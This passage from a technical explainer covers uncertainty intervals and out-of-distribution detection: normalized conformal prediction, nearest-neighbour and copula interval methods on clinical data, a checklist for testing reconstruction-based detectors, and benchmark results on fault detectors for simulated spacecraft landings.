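Ordinary conformal prediction takes the 95th percentile of the forecast errors on a calibration set, with a small correction for the size of the set, and adds it to and subtracts it from every forecast, so all intervals have the same width. The normalized version first divides each error by its uncertainty score. If the 95th percentile of these ratios is 2, a patient with a RUE of 1.5 gets an interval of ±3, and one with a RUE of 4 gets ±8.

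The paper proposes two alternatives that use the separate reconstruction error of each variable instead of the total, so that a peak in one vital sign does not disappear in the sum. The nearest-neighbor method works as follows:

1. Find the k calibration examples whose reconstruction errors are most similar to those of the new input, with k close to the square root of the number of examples.
2. Sort their forecast errors.
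3. Use the error in position ⌈0.95(k + 1)⌉ as the half-width of the interval.

The MIMIC data has 8,765 calibration examples, so k is 94 and the method takes the 91st smallest error. PhysioNet has only 1,244, which would give k = 35 and make the width equal to the largest of the 35 errors, so a single outlier could inflate it. The paper therefore uses k = 80 for PhysioNet and takes the 77th smallest error.

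The second method, a Gaussian copula, uses ranks to convert every reconstruction and forecast error to a normal scale, then fits a joint normal distribution to the converted errors. For a new input, it computes the 95th percentile of the forecast error given the input's reconstruction errors and converts that percentile back to the original units.

On MIMIC, both new methods came closer to 95% coverage than all the others, including normalized conformal prediction with RUE, but their intervals were slightly wider. On PhysioNet, the copula had better coverage than normalized RUE and the narrowest intervals, while the nearest-neighbor method had worse coverage. The paper reports coverage only on a relative scale from the best method to the worst, so the results don't show whether the best method covered 94% or 85% of the true values.

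Neither method keeps the exact conformal guarantee, because one selects its calibration examples to suit the new input and the other assumes a particular form of dependence between the errors. Both also assume that the relationship between reconstruction error and forecast error is the same in new patients as in the calibration patients, which is least certain for patients unlike those used for calibration. The decoder needs no labels, but the intervals do, because computing a forecast error requires the true value, which arrives a few minutes later in a hospital monitor.

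### Testing the finished detector

Hodge and colleagues recommend stating the requirement in measurable terms before development starts, such as a maximum false alarm rate at a given detection rate, and having independent testers check it. For a reconstruction detector on a small device, the test should go as follows:

1. Reset the threshold for the compressed model, using scores computed on the target device. In the earlier example, compression raised the average ID error from 1.0 to 1.5, so the old 95% threshold of 1.49 would flag about half of all familiar inputs.
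2. Measure detection on near and far OOD data separately. The detectors in the DataEval tutorial caught 86% to 100% of everyday photographs, which says little about their performance on 8s and 9s. Hodge and colleagues note that results depend heavily on the OOD samples chosen.
3. Rule out shortcuts. A CIFAR-10 picture is 32 pixels wide, so enlarging it to 224 makes it blurry, and a detector can recognize the blur without regard to what the picture shows. File compression leaves similar traces. Put all images through the same processing, then save some familiar images in the resolution and format of the OOD set. If the false alarm rate rises, the detector is picking up the file's properties.
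4. Keep the OOD data used for design choices apart from the test data. This applies to choosing the layer, the bottleneck width, the level of compression and the settings of a cumulative sum. The test set should contain different kinds of OOD input, since a random split of one kind only shows that the detector handles what the designer already had in mind.
5. Report the worst-case delay, both for computing one score and for raising the alarm after a change begins. Hodge and colleagues found that very few papers give run times and even fewer consider the worst case. The longest time in a test is only a lower bound on it.

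Cai and Koutsoukos also tested their detector on real recordings, with cloudy freeway driving as ID data and sunny residential streets as OOD data. It caught nearly every OOD sequence, but the weather, the surroundings and the recording all changed together, so we can't tell from this result which of them raised the score or whether the detector relied on a shortcut.

### Late alarms in OOD-RL-Bench

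Mittag and colleagues (July 2026) found that a fault detector can appear more accurate than it is if its score rises toward the end of a run even when nothing is wrong. Their benchmark injects nine kinds of fault, such as noisy sensors, delayed readings or a stuck engine, into simulated spacecraft landings. Each fault starts at step 166 of 500. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories diverge, had an AUROC of 0.901 when comparing steps before and after the fault. The same comparison on landings without any fault still gave 0.812.

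Mittag and colleagues therefore compared each step after a fault with the same step of a clean landing, which cut that detector's AUROC to 0.539. The table gives results on this fairer comparison, averaged over the nine faults. The delay is measured using each detector's own threshold, set on clean data, and a fault that never triggers an alarm counts as a delay of 334 steps.

| Detector | AUROC | False alarm rate at 95% detection | Average delay in steps |
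|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted next state | 0.874 | 37.8% | 272 |
| Statistics over a time window | 0.839 | 38.4% | 49 |
| Density of familiar states | 0.730 | 60.9% | 163 |
| Autoencoder | 0.705 | 66.8% | 130 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.649 | 74.3% | 109 |
| Cumulative sum | 0.495 | 80.6% | 146 |

The autoencoder was not the best detector for any fault. To catch 95% of faulty steps, it would have to flag two-thirds of the clean ones. Its delay averaged 130 steps overall, but the average ranged from 0.2 steps for the easiest fault to 282 for the hardest, and it often missed some faults altogether. The cumulative sum did even worse, although it had worked well for Cai and Koutsoukos. Accumulating a score over time helps only if the fault changes the score.

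The detector with the best AUROC was also among the slowest to raise an alarm, because its threshold was the highest score on held-out clean data. Most faulty steps scored above their clean counterparts but below that threshold. A lower threshold would have raised alarms earlier but also caused more false alarms. The results come from one simulated task with eight input variables and one trained controller, so the ranking may differ on other devices.
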